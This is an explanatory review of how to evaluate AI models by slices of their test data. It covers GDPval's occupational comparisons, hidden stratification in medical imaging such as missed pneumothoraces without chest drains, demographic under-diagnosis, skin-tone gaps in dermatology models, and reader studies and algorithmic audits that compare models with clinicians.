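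| Framework | Typical categories | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Reasoning, memory, world knowledge | Ten to twenty categories, drawn from established psychology; easy to report | May overlook abilities that people lack; a high score may not carry over to real work |
| Practical skills | Writing, coding, mathematics | Easy for users to interpret; many benchmarks already exist | Skill lists can run to about 14,000 entries, and a shortlist may be arbitrary; skills change over time and between cultures |
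| Deployed impacts | The tasks people actually use AI for | Useful to policymakers | Shifts with the economy and lags behind events |

Dividing a task by practical skill is probably the best starting point when deciding whether to replace people in a particular job, because the parts resemble the work. Usage records are a good source of weights for the parts, but only once people have begun using the system.

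Morris and colleagues plot a *jaggedness profile* for any of the three frameworks. For each category, it shows the model's distance from the human average in standard deviations, z. They clip z at a limit such as ±3 so that a few vastly superhuman scores don't swamp the rest, though they admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped values. They also track how J changes between models. It fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro because the newer model had improved more on its predecessor's weaker task. They suggest comparing the profile measured on benchmarks with the one that users experience. The two may differ if users struggle with prompting or if the benchmarks don't resemble their work.

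The profile is more useful than the index for finding weak slices, partly because the index depends on how the evaluator divides the task into categories. A model that is 2 deviations above people in mathematics and 1 below them in visual puzzles has an index of 1.5. If the evaluator splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and probability, and the model scores +2 in each, the index drops to 1.3 although the model hasn't changed. But because the profile clips scores, it can hide the size of a dangerous weakness from an evaluator looking for one. A model that is 8 deviations below people in some category appears at −3, the same as a model that is 3 below.

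### GDPval: dividing work by occupation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's attempt to compare AI with professionals across a broad range of office work. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total earnings in which at least 60% of the work is digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurse practitioners, film editors and real estate brokers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A typical task comes with reference files and asks for a finished product such as a legal brief or a care plan. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

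Human graders judge a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the task's occupation sees the request and two unlabelled pieces of work, one from a model and one from a professional, and ranks them. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the professional also wrote the task. In the original study, each model made three attempts at each task and three graders judged each attempt. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect, since graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

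GDPval scores have risen quickly. In the 2025 study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, don't include GDPval, so these figures describe models that are no longer the strongest.

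Adding ties to wins gives a higher score than the win rate alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the two measures separately. If a model's work were as good as the professionals' and 20% of comparisons ended in a tie, the model would win 40%, lose 40% and score 60%. A score slightly above 50% therefore doesn't show that a model is better than people, though 84.9% is far enough above 50% to avoid this problem.

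Another version of the test, GDPval-AA, compares models with one another, not with people. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, note that a language model does the grading. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, on a scale that sets another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. These scores don't measure whether any of the models is better or worse than a professional.

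### How much occupations differ

The overall score is compatible with very large differences between occupations. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, and each of the 44 occupations contributes an equal share of the tasks. By the bound in the previous section, the model could have lost every comparison in six occupations and still scored 84.9%. Its losses are surely more spread out than that, but the overall score can't show how much more.

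OpenAI has published less about GDPval's results for individual occupations than about the overall result. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, notes that the rates by occupation appear only in a small chart. *ORQA* sorts nine occupations into bands for its own comparison. Lawyers are in the top band, where models win at least 50% of the time. The rate is between 25% and 49% for real estate brokers and below 25% for nurse practitioners, so the gap between the highest and lowest occupations was more than 25 points. The bands seem to reflect the 2025 models, so the rate for nurse practitioners may well have risen since.

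### What one rate per occupation hides

Dividing tasks by occupation still leaves large, mixed groups. Models in the 2025 study did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Win rates also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time when the product was plain text, compared with 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. Part of that gap may come from differences between occupations, since Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the jobs that produce plain text tend to differ from those that produce other formats. Separating the effects of occupation and format would require dividing the tasks by both, and 220 tasks are too few for that.

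AI performance can differ widely between parts of the same occupation, as it does in accounting. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study by Mercor, a company that sells evaluation work, in which 12 junior accountants attempted four well-defined tasks and averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. But in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test on professional spreadsheets, which accountants also work with, the best of 20 model configurations passed only 38.3% of attempts. That pass rate doesn't compare models with people, who might do no better. Still, a single figure for accountants would average tasks that models complete reliably with tasks that they usually fail.

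Win rates also treat all losses alike. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and these experts most often rated its work usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the second expert preferred the model's version. Since these ratings covered only GPT-5's losses, they can't show whether professionals make catastrophic mistakes less often. An employer would need to know that before handing over work in which a single bad error could do serious damage.

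GDPval's 220 tasks touch 25 of O*NET's 35 skills (71%) but only 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks (14%), so its coverage looks good or poor depending on how finely one divides the work. GDPval excludes physical work, jobs that depend on talking to colleagues, and anything that needs proprietary software. It also gives the model full instructions, whereas professionals often have to work out what a client wants. GPT-5 did worse when given prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, describes 83 additional tasks that cover 36 more occupations and generally take longer. These tasks add breadth but don't address the work that happens between people.

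Some evaluators reject the occupational approach. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP or O*NET, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. They test 11 fields, including chip design and law, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. The benchmark is a reasonable way to track the strongest models, but an insurer can't use it to decide where to replace staff.

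### Finer slices need more cases

GDPval also makes the cost of fine slices easy to see. Suppose a model beats the professional on 80% of tasks at every level. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate, counting each task once:

| Level | Tasks | Tasks won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graded subset | 220 | 176 | 74% to 85% |
| One sector of five occupations | 25 | 20 | 59% to 93% |
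| One occupation | 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |

Even if the model wins all five tasks, the lower end of the interval is 48%, so five tasks can't show at this level that it beats professionals more often than not. Nine comparisons per task make each task's result more reliable, but they don't replace new tasks, because a model that misunderstands a request once will often misunderstand it again. Grading all 30 tasks that OpenAI has for each occupation would narrow the interval to between 61% and 92%.

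Dividing a fixed number of cases into K equal slices makes each slice's confidence interval roughly √K times as wide as the interval for the whole set. This limits how many slices are useful, so it makes sense to divide finely where an error would do the most harm and to leave low-stakes work in broad groups. Small, dangerous slices should also get a larger share of the test cases than they have of real work. The evaluator can then recover the overall figure by weighting each slice's result by its share of real work, using the identity from the previous section.

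### Failures that cross human categories

All these partitions, except some skill trees, start from distinctions that people already make, and there is some evidence that such distinctions also apply to models. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated separate tests for each occupation and found that occupations that were hard for models on these tests also tended to be hard on GDPval, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of scores.

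But a correlation of 0.67 leaves plenty of exceptions. Models averaged 82.8% on *ORQA*'s questions for nurse practitioners and 42.2% on those for lawyers, even though nurse practitioners were in GDPval's lowest band and lawyers were in its highest. These numbers are rough, because *ORQA* has only three to nine questions for each of these occupations. *ORQA* suggests that the difference may come from the type of answer. Its questions require the specific provision that applies, while GDPval's tasks require long documents. If so, the models can do some parts of a lawyer's job but not others.

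Dividing a task by scientific field can also hide large differences between questions. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models for as many distinct, coherent ideas as possible on each of 155 research questions. The models did better in some fields than others, but their results also varied greatly from question to question, and the stronger models varied more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its contemporaries produced many ideas on some questions and very few on others. These models are old now, and the study had no human baseline. People might vary as much, but an average for "neuroscience" would still be a poor guide to how a model performs on any particular question.

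Some failures don't fit any category that a professional would think to use. In the GDPval study, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares. A new prompt, whose first instruction banned an unusual hyphen character, eliminated them. If the results had been divided by occupation, this fault would have looked like slightly worse work in every job that produces PDFs. A list of hazards would probably have missed it too, since human professionals don't make this mistake. An evaluator who keeps the outputs and graders' comments for each task, as well as the win rates, can at least regroup the errors if someone later finds a pattern like this.

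## Relabelled test sets: failures hidden in medical images

Medical images usually come with coarse labels. A chest X-ray might be labelled "pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse) with no record of how large the collapse was or whether doctors had already treated it. If a model misses mainly the small, untreated cases, sorting its results by label won't reveal this. To check, an evaluator can have an expert add finer labels to the test set and then score the model on each new subgroup. The much larger training set doesn't need relabelling.

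Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The term means poor performance on an important slice that the dataset's labels don't distinguish. It comes from genetics, according to Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon's essay *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*. The medical results first appeared in a shorter preprint by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019).

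### Three ways to find a hidden slice

In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subtypes of a diagnosis, labels every test case with its subtype, and measures the model on each subtype. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for MURA, a public set of bone and joint X-rays with only two labels, normal and abnormal. A radiologist had identified subtypes among the abnormal images, including fractures, implanted metal and degenerative joint disease (wear in the joints). A model trained on 13,942 cases and tested on 714 had an AUC of 0.91 overall, but 0.98 on metal and 0.76 on degenerative disease. The same method showed that a hip-fracture model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones.

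The expert's list can leave out important subtypes, go out of date as new treatments or diseases appear, or be too long to use. One well-known skin-disease dataset has more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, but its developers reported results only for a few broad ones. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose that professional bodies write one list for each medical task, and that regulators ask for results only on slices where a model is likely to be weak and a mistake would be dangerous. If a test set has too few of those cases, developers would collect more of them instead of thousands of random cases.

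In *error auditing*, an expert looks through the model's missed cases and false alarms for a shared feature, labels that feature across the whole test set, and compares the model's results on cases with and without it. Labelling the whole set matters because a feature that is common among the errors may be just as common among the other cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the test set for drains:

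| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 85% |

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out, so it normally appears on an X-ray only after someone has diagnosed the pneumothorax. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so a model could score well by learning to spot the tube. But such a model is least useful for undiagnosed patients, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Those patients made up only a fifth of the pneumothorax cases, and the overall AUC gave little sign of the problem.

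An auditor can easily overlook a rare slice because it produces few errors. A slice found among the errors also needs confirming on new cases, because it was chosen after the fact. The gap here is large and has an obvious mechanism, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

*Algorithmic measurement* uses software to propose the slices. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before giving its answer, and images that it processes similarly get similar numbers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped these lists with *k-means clustering*, which sorts cases into a chosen number of clusters, each around a centre. They tried two to five clusters. Each time, they took the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. An expert would then look at the images to work out what distinguishes the two clusters.

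For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error one. Clustering failed on MURA, where degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, so an expert comparing them would probably not have noticed it. Clustering can separate a slice only if the network already represents it differently from other cases. Even the successful test with drains was easier than real use, because the researchers knew which slice they hoped to find. Later algorithms, such as Domino, search more systematically.

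### Four causes of a weak slice

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues identify four causes of hidden stratification. A slice may have too few training examples (low prevalence), or its labels may often be wrong. Its distinguishing features may be subtle, as in a hairline fracture. The model may also rely on a *spurious correlation*. In that case it uses a feature, such as the drain, that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't part of it, and may then fail on cases without that feature.

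Evidence for the first two causes includes an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad categories, each divided into five narrower ones. The researchers trained a model on the broad categories only. Its accuracy on the worst narrow category was sometimes more than 30 percentage points below its accuracy on the corresponding broad category. Shuffling the narrow labels at random reduced the variation in accuracy between them by 66% on average, so chance couldn't explain most of the original variation.

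They then removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training images. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. In another run, they mislabelled a quarter of the mountain images. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on its broad category fell from 87% to 82%. Because the researchers changed one thing at a time, these results are good evidence that scarce examples and bad labels cause weak slices.

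The evidence on subtle features and spurious correlations comes from comparing existing slices, which usually differ in several ways. In MURA, the original labels marked only 60% of degenerative cases as abnormal, and the disease is hard to see. Implanted metal was rarer than fractures and less reliably labelled, but the model detected it best, probably because metal is easy to see on an X-ray. An evaluator therefore can't predict which slices will be weak just by counting training examples. A weak slice may also do little harm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the failure on degenerative disease clinically unimportant because the disease is rarely an unexpected or serious finding.

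### A pneumothorax model without the weakness

A model can avoid the drain problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings on chest X-rays. Three specialist radiologists labelled the 2,557 test studies, with access to patients' other scans and reports. The model's overall AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form that pushes the organs in the chest to one side. In patients without a drain, the AUCs were slightly higher, at 0.986 and 0.998.

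The study checked four slices for each form: patients without drains, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were lying down or only partly upright. The model was non-inferior in all eight comparisons, with a margin that allowed a slice's AUC to be up to 0.05 below the overall AUC. This margin is generous for such an accurate model. At an AUC of 0.981, the model scores a random healthy patient above a random patient with a simple pneumothorax 1.9% of the time, and the margin would allow 6.9%. But the results didn't depend on the wide margin, because no confidence interval for the difference went below −0.030, the lower end for simple pneumothorax in patients who weren't upright. For patients without drains, the lower end was −0.002.

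Annalise.ai, which sells the model, funded the study, and nine of the 11 authors were employees or on secondment there. Oakden-Rayner, who declared no competing interests, was also an author. More importantly, the test images came from the same population as the training images, so the model might still fail at an unfamiliar hospital. The test set also had only 65 simple and 39 tension pneumothoraces without a drain. Each slice was compared with a total that included it, which makes differences look smaller than they would if patients with and without drains were compared directly.

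Seah and colleagues attribute the model's resilience to its detailed training labels. Body position was the only feature they tested that wasn't among the 124 findings, and it showed the largest drop, but a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. The commercial model differed from the older one in its training data and design as well as its labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of labelling.

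### Under-diagnosis on chest X-rays

Some hidden failures can be found without new medical labels, because hospitals already record patients' age, sex and insurance. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three American datasets and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They measured *under-diagnosis*, the share of ill patients whom a model labelled "no finding". The models' average AUCs ranged from 0.805 to 0.859.

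In MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the model under-diagnosed women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid (public insurance mainly for people with low incomes) more often than other groups. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. In November 2025, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* reported such gaps for a newer baseline model. Among groups defined by sex and race, the highest and lowest under-diagnosis rates were 26.0 points apart on MIMIC-CXR and 12.3 points apart on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. Training the model first on synthetic images reduced the gaps to 21.0 and 9.9 points.

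The pattern didn't hold in the third dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health, where the most under-diagnosed groups were men and people over 80. The institutes' hospital admits patients for research, and the over-80 group was very small.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the failures aren't just random noise, because the under-diagnosed groups also had fewer false alarms. The models were more likely to label these patients healthy, whether or not they were ill. But a model can do this because a group really is healthier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and a model clears 40 of the ill and 850 of the healthy. Among 1,000 old patients, 600 are ill, and the model clears 60 of the ill and 240 of the healthy. The under-diagnosis rate is 40% for the young and 10% for the old, but a "no finding" result is wrong for only 4.5% of the young patients who get one, compared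 with 20% of the old. The study found a similar reversal, with "no finding" more reliable for younger patients and women. Under-diagnosis still seems the better measure if the model decides who sees a doctor, since it counts the ill patients the model would send away.

Critics also questioned the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) argued that such noisy labels made it impossible to separate bias in the algorithm from bias in the data. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) cites an F1 score of 54.3% for the "no finding" label on MIMIC-CXR. (F1 combines the share of a label's uses that are correct with the share of true cases that receive it; 100% is perfect.) For that study, a radiologist reread a sample of reports and found no significant difference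 in label quality between sexes or ethnic groups. However, bad labels may explain the models' poor results on the oldest patients.

Later work has kept finding gaps, but their size depends on the measure. A June 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, describes an analysis of CheXpert by Glocker and colleagues that scored models by sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. This score was 6.8% to 7.8% lower than the average across groups for women on "no finding", and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

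A gap between demographic groups can also reflect differences in what their images show. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 study of mammograms, found no significant association between missed abnormalities and either race or breast density. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, did raise the risk of a miss, even after the researchers adjusted for race, density and age. An evaluator who checked only demographic groups could easily have overlooked this effect.

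### Skin tone and unfamiliar diseases

In dermatology, researchers have tried to separate the effect of the patient from the effect of the disease. Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, collected 440 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, all with a biopsy result. They matched lesions on dark skin with lesions on light skin that had the same diagnosis where possible, giving 207 dark-skin images with 48 cancers and 208 light-skin images with 49. They then tested three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant:

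| Model | AUC on its original test set | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

All three models did much worse on these images than on their original test sets, even for light skin. One reason is that doctors had found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy, which makes the set harder than ordinary practice. Removing rare diseases closed the gap between skin tones for ModelDerm but not for the other two. The confidence intervals for these AUCs are wide, and the differences in sensitivity are more convincing. ModelDerm caught 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm caught 69% and 23%. HAM 10000 had the highest overall AUC of the three on the new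 images but caught only 4% of the cancers, because the threshold chosen on its original data was far too strict for the new images.

Later studies mostly agree that models do worse on darker skin. A December 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, estimated an average AUC difference of 0.07. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review from the same year, describes a test on 324 images with biopsy results in which ChatGPT-4o had lower sensitivity and specificity for melanoma on darker skin. In *Predictive Representativity* (2025), models kept an overall accuracy of about 72% when tested on 165 images from Bogotá, but the share of their cancer warnings that were correct differed between skin tones.

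In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) argue that unfamiliar diseases are a larger problem than skin tone. They took a network trained on skin cancers, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its output. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each category) was 0.62 on cancer images but 0.21 on a dataset mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions the network had never seen. On an expanded version of Daneshjou's dataset, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.10 to 0.18 across four networks. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, while another did worst on the darkest.

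The drop of 0.41 can't be compared directly with the skin-tone gap of 0.14 because the two are on different scales. The skin-tone test had two possible answers, so guessing scores 0.5, and the gap covers more than a quarter of the range between guessing and a perfect score. The disease test had seven categories, so guessing scores about 0.14. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, too few to establish which group fares worst. The study gives good reason to test models on the diseases a clinic sees, but the effect of skin tone remains uncertain.

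Better data would help settle the question. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, an October 2026 review, notes that studies of skin examination with a magnifying instrument rarely report sensitivity or specificity by skin type. Most of the studies that compare skin tones use the Fitzpatrick scale. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that this scale was never designed as a general measure of skin tone.

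### The best model on average at a new hospital

Hidden slices can also mislead a hospital choosing between models. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate at a new site too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that this relationship can reverse for a large part of the new data. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four datasets and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

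An AI system can beat humans on average but do worse than them on a subset of the images, because a large lead on the remaining images can outweigh a smaller deficit on that subset. This can happen even when the subset contains most of the patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues found these subsets with an algorithm that searches for images on which the generally better models do worse. In each dataset, they recorded the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (about −0.3). It ranged from 6% of the new data for a set of sketches to about 75% for chest X-rays. For tissue slides from two hospitals, it was 25% and 40%. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote both this study and the under-diagnosis study, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

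This slightly overstates the result. A negative correlation means that better models tend to do worse on the subset, but the best one need not come last. The subsets also came from a search, so some reversal is expected. To guard against this, the researchers checked the correlations on models they hadn't used in the search, though on the same images. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficult cases alone don't explain the reversal.

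These subsets are difficult to use as slices because they are hard to describe. The chest X-ray subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs), but AI-generated descriptions for other datasets were inconsistent. The reversal also didn't appear in models that learn from images and text without specific training on these tasks. Their correlations on the subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, though some of the models may have been trained on the public test images.

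### Whether people find the same cases hard

Most of these studies compare one model's results across subsets of the test data, or compare several models. They have no human results on the same subsets, so they can't show that people would do better. Radiologists also often miss small, untreated pneumothoraces, and doctors under-diagnose some of the same groups that the chest X-ray models did. An AUC of 0.77 on patients without drains is a clear warning about the model, but it's a reason to prefer radiologists only if they do better on those patients.

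In a rare comparison with people, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports, against three radiologists on the same 666 CheXpert images. Radiologists also provided the correct labels, which avoids much of the dispute about labels extracted by software. CheXzero's AUCs on three conditions were between 0.917 and 0.938, comparable to or better than the radiologists' performance. But the difference in missed diagnoses between groups, such as white men and Black women, was larger for the model than for the radiologists.

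As with jaggedness, a larger gap doesn't mean the model was worse than people for any group. To decide whether the model could replace radiologists, a hospital would need both their miss rates for each group and the false alarms that came with them. The sample is also small once divided by disease, sex and race. Some of the study's p-values are below 10⁻²⁰⁰, which seems implausible for 666 images and may come from treating repeated resamples of the data as independent evidence.

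Yang and colleagues also found a possible source of the gaps. A simple classifier could identify Black patients from CheXzero's internal representation of an X-ray with an AUC of 0.78, whereas radiologists were barely better than chance at recognising race. The model may be using such information as a shortcut, much as the older model used the chest drain. If so, it could make mistakes on patients whom radiologists have no particular trouble diagnosing.

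## Head-to-head comparisons with clinicians, group by group

To learn whether people would do better than a model in the groups where it is weak, an evaluator has to give both the same cases. In a *reader study*, several clinicians and the model judge one set of images, and later scans, biopsies or surgery establish the right answers. Neither side can gain from having easier patients, and if a group is hard for everyone, the clinicians' results will show it. But clinicians can read only a few hundred images, so a rare group may contain just a handful of cases. Researchers can get more cases by scoring decisions that clinicians made in ordinary practice years earlier. One such study covers more than 100,000 women but still has too few cases in some groups.

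### A hip-fracture model and five radiologists

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested a model that looks for hip fractures on X-rays from emergency departments. They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They drew 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips at random from other patients at the hospital, and established the diagnoses from surgical records, follow-up scans and X-ray reports. Five radiologists read the same 400 images. The model's AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, which gave it higher sensitivity and specificity than any of the five.

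A radiologist on the team had also listed the types of fracture in advance and labelled each case, so the researchers could compare the AI with the clinicians on each type. Displacement is how far the broken parts have moved out of position.

| Group | Cases | Radiologists, AUC | Model, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| Mild displacement | 61 | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| Moderate displacement | 56 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
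| Severe displacement | 74 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
| Fractures below the trochanters | 6 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| All | 400 | 0.969 | 0.994 |

The model did worse than the clinicians only on subtle fractures. It did better in every other group the researchers reported, including both sexes and all four age bands. Subtle fractures are also where hospitals most need help, because they are the main reason that up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from the first X-ray and need further scans.

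Nine cases are too few to establish that the model is worse, though. If the AUC is calculated from those nine and all 200 unfractured hips, a single fracture that scored lower than about a third of them would explain the model's entire shortfall from a perfect score.

The human scores also depend on how the researchers counted uncertain answers. Radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "likely fracture", "likely not a fracture" or "no fracture", and they used the two middle answers to request further imaging. The main analysis counted only "definitely fracture" as positive, because the hospital hoped to use the model to send patients to surgery without more scans. When the researchers also counted "likely fracture" as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, cutting the model's lead by nearly two thirds. Radiologists are probably uncertain most often about subtle fractures,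 so the strict count may understate their performance in the group where they were already ahead.

Reading conditions also mattered. Three other radiologists who used ordinary ward monitors had a pooled AUC of 0.943, and five doctors who weren't radiologists had 0.902. In an emergency department at night, the non-radiologists may be the ones the model would replace.

### How to average several readers

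A model has one AUC, but five radiologists who each answer yes or no give five pairs of sensitivity and specificity. Averaging the sensitivities and averaging the specificities makes the radiologists look worse than they are, as *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) explains. The paper cites a review in which at least 70% of papers comparing people with AI summarized human performance in this or a similar way.

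Averaging the sensitivity and specificity of radiologists who use different thresholds understates their skill, because the two measures trade off along a curve and the midpoint of two points on that curve lies below it. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists differ in how readily they call a fracture. One catches 93% of fractures and clears 70% of healthy hips, while the other catches 70% and clears 93%. They average 81.5% on both measures. Under the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, a radiologist with the same skill and a threshold halfway between theirs would score about 84% on both. An AI system that scored 83% on both would therefore beat the "average radiologist" while being less skilled than either of the real ones.

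The remedy comes from meta-analysis, which statisticians have long used to combine studies of a diagnostic test. Researchers treat each reader as a study, fit a *summary ROC curve* through all the readers' results, and compare the area under it, the human AUC, with the model's AUC. The confidence interval for the human AUC accounts for the small number of readers as well as the number of cases, whereas the usual interval for an average accounts only for the number of cases.

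The choice of method can change who wins. In a skin-cancer study by Esteva and colleagues, the average of 22 dermatologists fell below the model's curve. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer refitted the data and got an AUC of 0.97 for the dermatologists (interval 0.96 to 0.98), against 0.94 for the model. They also re-examined CheXNet, a pneumonia model whose developers had reported that it significantly outperformed radiologists. The model's AUC was 0.77 and the radiologists' was 0.73, but with four readers and about 60 cases of pneumonia, the human interval ran from 0.66 to 0.83. For most of the studies, they had to estimate each reader's results from published graphs, so the figures are approximate.

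The hip-fracture study used this method, so its overall result is fairer to the radiologists than most. But its results for small subgroups are still imprecise. For subtle fractures, the human AUC comes from a curve through five points, and changing one answer moves a radiologist's sensitivity by 11 percentage points.

### The medical algorithmic audit

After the comparison, the hip-fracture team looked for the model's worst mistakes. They followed the procedure in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which was adapted from an earlier framework for auditing AI inside companies. The procedure is based on the premise that a model as accurate as a radiologist will still make different mistakes. About 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, which happen when a finding is faint, or when a reader doesn't search the whole image or stops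 after spotting one abnormality. A model always processes the whole image, but it can rely on a feature unrelated to the disease.

The audit has five steps:

1. *Scoping* sets down what the system is for and what good it should do. The hip model was meant to detect fractures so that patients reach surgery sooner and have fewer scans.
2. *Mapping* traces how a case passes through the system and the clinic, and lists what could go wrong. The auditors rank these hazards by failure mode and effects analysis. In the hip audit, they scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4 and left out the usual score for how easily staff would notice a failure, because staff could hardly notice most of them.
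3. *Artifact collection* gathers the test data, descriptions of the training data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model itself.
4. *Testing* looks for groups of cases on which the model fails.
5. *Reflection* weighs the results and decides what to do. Developers can retrain the model or move its threshold. A hospital can add human checks, keep certain patients away from the model, or stop using it.

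Auditors test groups from three sources. Some are defined by patient characteristics that most studies already record, such as age and sex. Specialists name others in advance because they matter for the task, as the radiologist did with types of fracture. The rest come from error auditing, the method that exposed the chest-drain problem.

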